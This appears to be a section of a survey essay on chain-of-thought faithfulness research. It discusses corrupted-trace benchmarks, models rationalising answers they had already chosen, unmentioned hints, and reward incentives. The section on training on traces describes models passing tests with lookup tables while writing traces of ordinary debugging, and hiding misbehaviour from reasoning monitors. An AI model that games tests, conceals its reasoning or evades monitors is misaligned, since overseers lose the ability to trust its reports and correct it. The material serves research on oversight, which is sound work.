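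Asking a model for a verdict may understate its ability to detect damage. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that a bias towards "yes" distorts answers to such questions, so the benchmark instead corrupts a model's answer and records its unprompted reaction. In Napa and colleagues' test, a model that always said "yes" would score 50%, so the bias could hide an ability to detect damage but couldn't create the appearance of one. A model might also react to an odd trace without being able to report what was odd. The tested models had no special training, whereas CSR gives a model an incentive to get better at detecting damage.

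How well models detect damaged reasoning depends heavily on the type of damage. When Napa and colleagues told the models the type of edit and asked which step it affected, the models located only a few per cent of deleted or paraphrased steps, but between 42.5% and 89.5% of irrelevant inserted steps. In a related test, detection fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the rest.

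This is a reason to avoid glaring edits in training, such as a fact about Tokyo in the middle of a sum. Akter and colleagues use a learned editor to address this, although their anti-gaming test can't show whether it works. A stronger remedy is to alter the trace so that it is coherent throughout and leads to one particular wrong answer, and to require the model to give that answer. If there are several answer options, noticing the alteration doesn't reveal which one to give, so the model has to read the trace.

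### Copying the conclusion

A single model, like FRODO's pair of models, can copy a conclusion that its stated reasons didn't produce. In the physics example, it might settle on B as soon as it reads the user's remark, write the four sentences about friction and a last line that states B, and then copy its answer from that line.

Splitting the trace t into its reasons r and its stated conclusion c shows where the problem lies:

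p(t, a | q) = p(r | q) p(c | q, r) p(a | q, r, c)

A test that alters a finished trace and then checks the answer measures only the last factor, so the model scores well as long as a follows c. Whether the reasons matter depends on the middle factor, p(c | q, r), and in this example the model draws c from the question rather than from the reasons.

Some evidence suggests that models settle on answers early. Cox and colleagues (2026), cited by Angdembay and colleagues, decoded answers from models' internal states before the models had written any trace. Early commitment could help explain why the step-removal score ranks unfaithful traces above faithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that wrote its trace to justify an answer it had already chosen may have no other way to reach that answer. Removing a step would then have more effect, which would make the trace look more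 faithful.

One test of this explanation used traces from problems that a model first got wrong, then got right after a hint that the trace didn't mention. The step-removal score's AUROC was 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen2.5-7B, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. However, the comparison favours the explanation because the genuine traces came from problems that the models could already solve without help.

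Those models weren't trained to make their answers depend on their traces. The closest evidence from models that were comes from the CRoS experiments, where the truncation bonuses produced brief traces, most of which didn't derive the answer.

A researcher can test a stated reason by altering it, deleting everything after it, and having the model write the conclusion again. If "the surface is icy" becomes "the surface is rough" and the model still concludes B, that reason probably had little effect on the conclusion. LIFT trains on this kind of continuation. The result is clear only if the altered reason was essential, since the remaining reasons might support B on their own.

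Another possible remedy is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states. Angdembay and colleagues asked seven open models either to solve maths problems or to justify a given correct answer. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of reasoning trace in every model. But in the two models with human-labelled traces, these probes gave no reliable signal on the traces labelled unfaithful. Probes trained on the hinted traces did slightly better in Llama, with an average AUROC of 0.616 on wrong answers. A probe that easily detects rationalisations written on request may therefore miss ordinary ones.

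### Leaving out the double-check

If the objective rewards only indispensable steps, a model gets no reward for checking the subtraction in the crayons problem. It can raise its score by leaving out the check. The added-mistakes bonus in the CRoS experiments seemed to encourage this kind of omission.

The CSR results show the same incentive. On HotpotQA, COS was 92.1% when the edit was to an entity that linked two documents, but 48.3% when several lines of reasoning supported the answer. Akter and colleagues count the lower figure as a failure. A model could avoid the lower score by giving only one line of reasoning, though the paper doesn't report whether any model did so.

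Their remedy is to edit two or three operators at once, which raised COS by 4.2 points in cases with redundant reasoning. A similar rule could decide which steps deserve credit:

credit for step i = 1 if, for some other step j, removing j alone leaves the answer the same but removing i and j together changes it

Under this rule, the subtraction and the check each earn credit if removing them together changes the answer. An idle remark earns nothing, because removing it along with another step has the same effect as removing the other step alone. The rule still fails if the model can get 12 directly from the question, because removing any combination of steps would then leave the answer unchanged.

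### Penalising a model for correcting a mistake

CSR penalises a model for correcting a planted mistake. For example, if 20 − 8 in the trace is changed to 20 + 8, the model is penalised for still answering 12. Training a model to follow every altered trace could therefore make it worse at recovering from its own errors.

A recovery is less useful to someone reading the trace, though, if the model doesn't mention the error. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguished these silent recoveries from stated ones. They took correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B to maths word problems, changed a number that the final answer depended on, deleted the rest of the solution and let the model continue. Human readers then classed a recovery as faithful if the model identified the error in its text, and as unfaithful if it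 reached the correct answer without doing so.

All three models recovered more often when the number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. But the two kinds of recovery responded differently:

| Model | Stated recoveries, larger error | Silent recoveries, larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | More | Fewer |
| Claude 3 Opus | Slightly fewer | Many more |
| Llama 3 70B | Slightly more | Many more |

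In another experiment, which used only GPT-4, stated recoveries were most common when the correct number had appeared earlier in the text, and least common when the error appeared twice. Silent recoveries varied less. Yee and colleagues conclude that distinct mechanisms produce the two behaviours, and that training might reduce one without the other. That is plausible, but a single mechanism could also produce this pattern if the model sometimes leaves its correction unwritten. Asking the models to notice and fix mistakes increased stated recoveries in all three models and generally reduced silent ones.

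A test can only separate the two if the model has room to write after the altered step. CSR supplies a complete altered trace and reads the answer immediately, so any recovery has to be silent. Suppose a test instead stops the trace after "20 + 8 = 28" and lets the model continue:

| Continuation | Answer | Score for changed answers | Score that accepts stated corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jessie has 28 dollars left." | 28 | Pass | Pass |
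| "That's wrong. She spent the 8 dollars, so 20 − 8 = 12." | 12 | Fail | Pass |
| "Jessie has 12 dollars left." | 12 | Fail | Fail |

RFEval goes part of the way, since it also lets the model continue, but read literally it still fails the second row.

The second row doesn't show whether the model used the correction it wrote. One could test this by changing the correction to "20 − 9 = 11" and checking whether the answer becomes 11. If it stays at 12, the model may have got 12 directly from the question, or it may have corrected the new mistake too. Letting the model continue once more would show whether it writes another correction.

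Developers would also need to stop a model from announcing corrections out of habit. They could detect this by including intact traces in the test, because a model that has learned to write "that's wrong" for credit will sometimes write it after a correct step. Scoring could be difficult. Yee and colleagues couldn't get a language model to classify recoveries accurately, so they relied on people, although much stronger models are now available.

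### Leaving out the cue

A trace can determine the answer and still omit what shaped the trace. In one example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered E to an algebra problem. When the user suggested B, the correct answer, the model wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the suggestion, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that it played a part.

A model that gets a problem wrong without a hint and right with it may not have used the hint. When the researchers retried such problems without the hint, the model solved 59% of them on a single new attempt. One change from wrong to right is therefore weak evidence that a particular trace relied on the hint.

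Zaman and Srivastava provide better evidence, averaged over many questions, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They added a hint pointing to an answer b that the model hadn't originally chosen, and studied traces that didn't mention it. If q′ is the question with the hint and t′ is the trace that the model wrote for it, then

direct effect = average of p(b | q′, t) − p(b | q, t)

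indirect effect = average of p(b | q, t′) − p(b | q, t)

The indirect effect is measured on the question without the hint, so only the trace can carry the hint's influence. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. So the trace had carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning its source.

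Metadata that stated the answer mostly affected the model's answer directly, whereas black squares next to an option mostly affected it through the reasoning trace. In Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the traces written with metadata hints made the suggested answer less likely, so a trace can also counteract a hint.

Strengthening the step from trace to answer can't remove this problem, because that step already works. CST addresses the problem, but only for cues that someone has thought to test.

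### Whether a faithful trace has to mention every influence

Zaman and Srivastava draw a more favourable conclusion from the same results. A transformer's computation is spread over many components, and a few sentences can't describe all of it. They argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because what it includes can still reflect how the model reached its answer.

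In one set of experiments, at least 80% of traces did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. Some of these traces passed other tests. Replacing the trace with dots changed more than 20% of answers in many settings, and up to 60% in one. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning found at least one influential step in at least half of the traces that it could test.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses per question to see whether any would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the two Llama models. When the hint was metadata or black squares, the chance hardly rose with more samples. They take the rise as evidence that many omissions come from compression, since further samples included what a single trace had left out.

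This part of the argument is weak. If each trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. The chance of at least one mention always rises with more samples unless it is already 0% or 100%, so we can't tell from the rise why the other traces omitted it. The flat results for black squares could mean that mentions were very rare. A person overseeing the model will also usually read only one trace.

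The language model that looked for mentions was also unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dot and unlearning tests on traces that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

Jia and colleagues set a stricter standard that includes completeness. A faithful trace has to contain enough information to determine the answer, the model has to use it, and the question should add almost nothing once the trace is known:

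I(a; q | t) ≈ 0

A trace can be necessary for the answer and still omit relevant information from the prompt. If faithfulness requires the trace to include all the information that affects the answer, then a hint that affects the answer without appearing in the trace makes the trace unfaithful, however well it describes the rest of the reasoning.

The definition doesn't fully answer Zaman and Srivastava, though. In the physics example, I(a; q | t) can be zero even when the trace omits the remark that biased it, and the omission still misleads the reader. A trace should disclose an influence if removing it would change the answer, but it doesn't need to list every fact about friction that the model learned in training.

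Some of this disagreement is about the word "faithful". Zaman and Srivastava accept that it is useful to measure whether a model mentions a known hint. But they worry that developers will train models to mention a few artificial hints and mistake this for general honesty. One such method trains models to admit reward hacking, and they note that its tests closely resemble its training data. They would prefer more general objectives that reveal real influences, but don't specify one.

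### The dispute over training on traces

Some researchers think developers should avoid any training pressure on reasoning traces. If a grader rewards traces that look good, the model may learn to write better-looking traces without changing what it does. Past findings suggest that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to hide misbehaviour. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that its automated graders do not have access to the trace during reinforcement learning.

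The opposing view is that the effect depends on what the training rewards. Suppose a model can't repair a faulty program but can pass the visible tests with a lookup table. Passing earns a reward of 1. One developer subtracts 1 if the trace mentions a lookup table, and another subtracts 1 if the program contains a lookup table that the trace doesn't mention.

| Behaviour | Passing tests only | Penalty for a suspicious trace | Penalty for concealment |
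|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it can't repair the program | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses a lookup table and describes it in the trace | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses a lookup table but describes ordinary debugging | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If training penalises suspicious reasoning traces, the model's best strategy is to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Penalising concealment instead leads the model to cheat openly, which is easier to catch. The incentive to hide returns if the developer later punishes the model for what it discloses.

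The concealment penalty also requires a program that can find the lookup table without relying on the trace. CST has a comparable independent check, which is to remove the cue and record the new answer. Without such a check, developers can only reward admissions that seem plausible, and a model may learn to report influences that didn't affect it.

Training still changes the reasoning trace when it is hidden from graders, because GRPO changes the probability of the whole response. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, disclosure of wrong hints fell during standard training. GPT-6 Astra's traces were also harder to monitor than its predecessor's, although this could have many causes.

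CoT Gradient avoids part of the dispute. It adds no reward for the trace's wording and uses no monitor or simulator during training, so the model isn't rewarded for writing reasoning that satisfies a grader. But the model still used lookup tables, as with the concealment penalty.

Rewarding dependence on the trace may have another advantage over rewarding the trace's appearance. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu et al.) cites Emmons et al. (2025), who found that models have more difficulty evading a monitor when they need to do the task's computation in the trace. A model that can't reach the answer without writing out the real steps loses accuracy if it hides them, whereas on questions it can answer without a trace, it can write whatever satisfies the monitor and still be as accurate.
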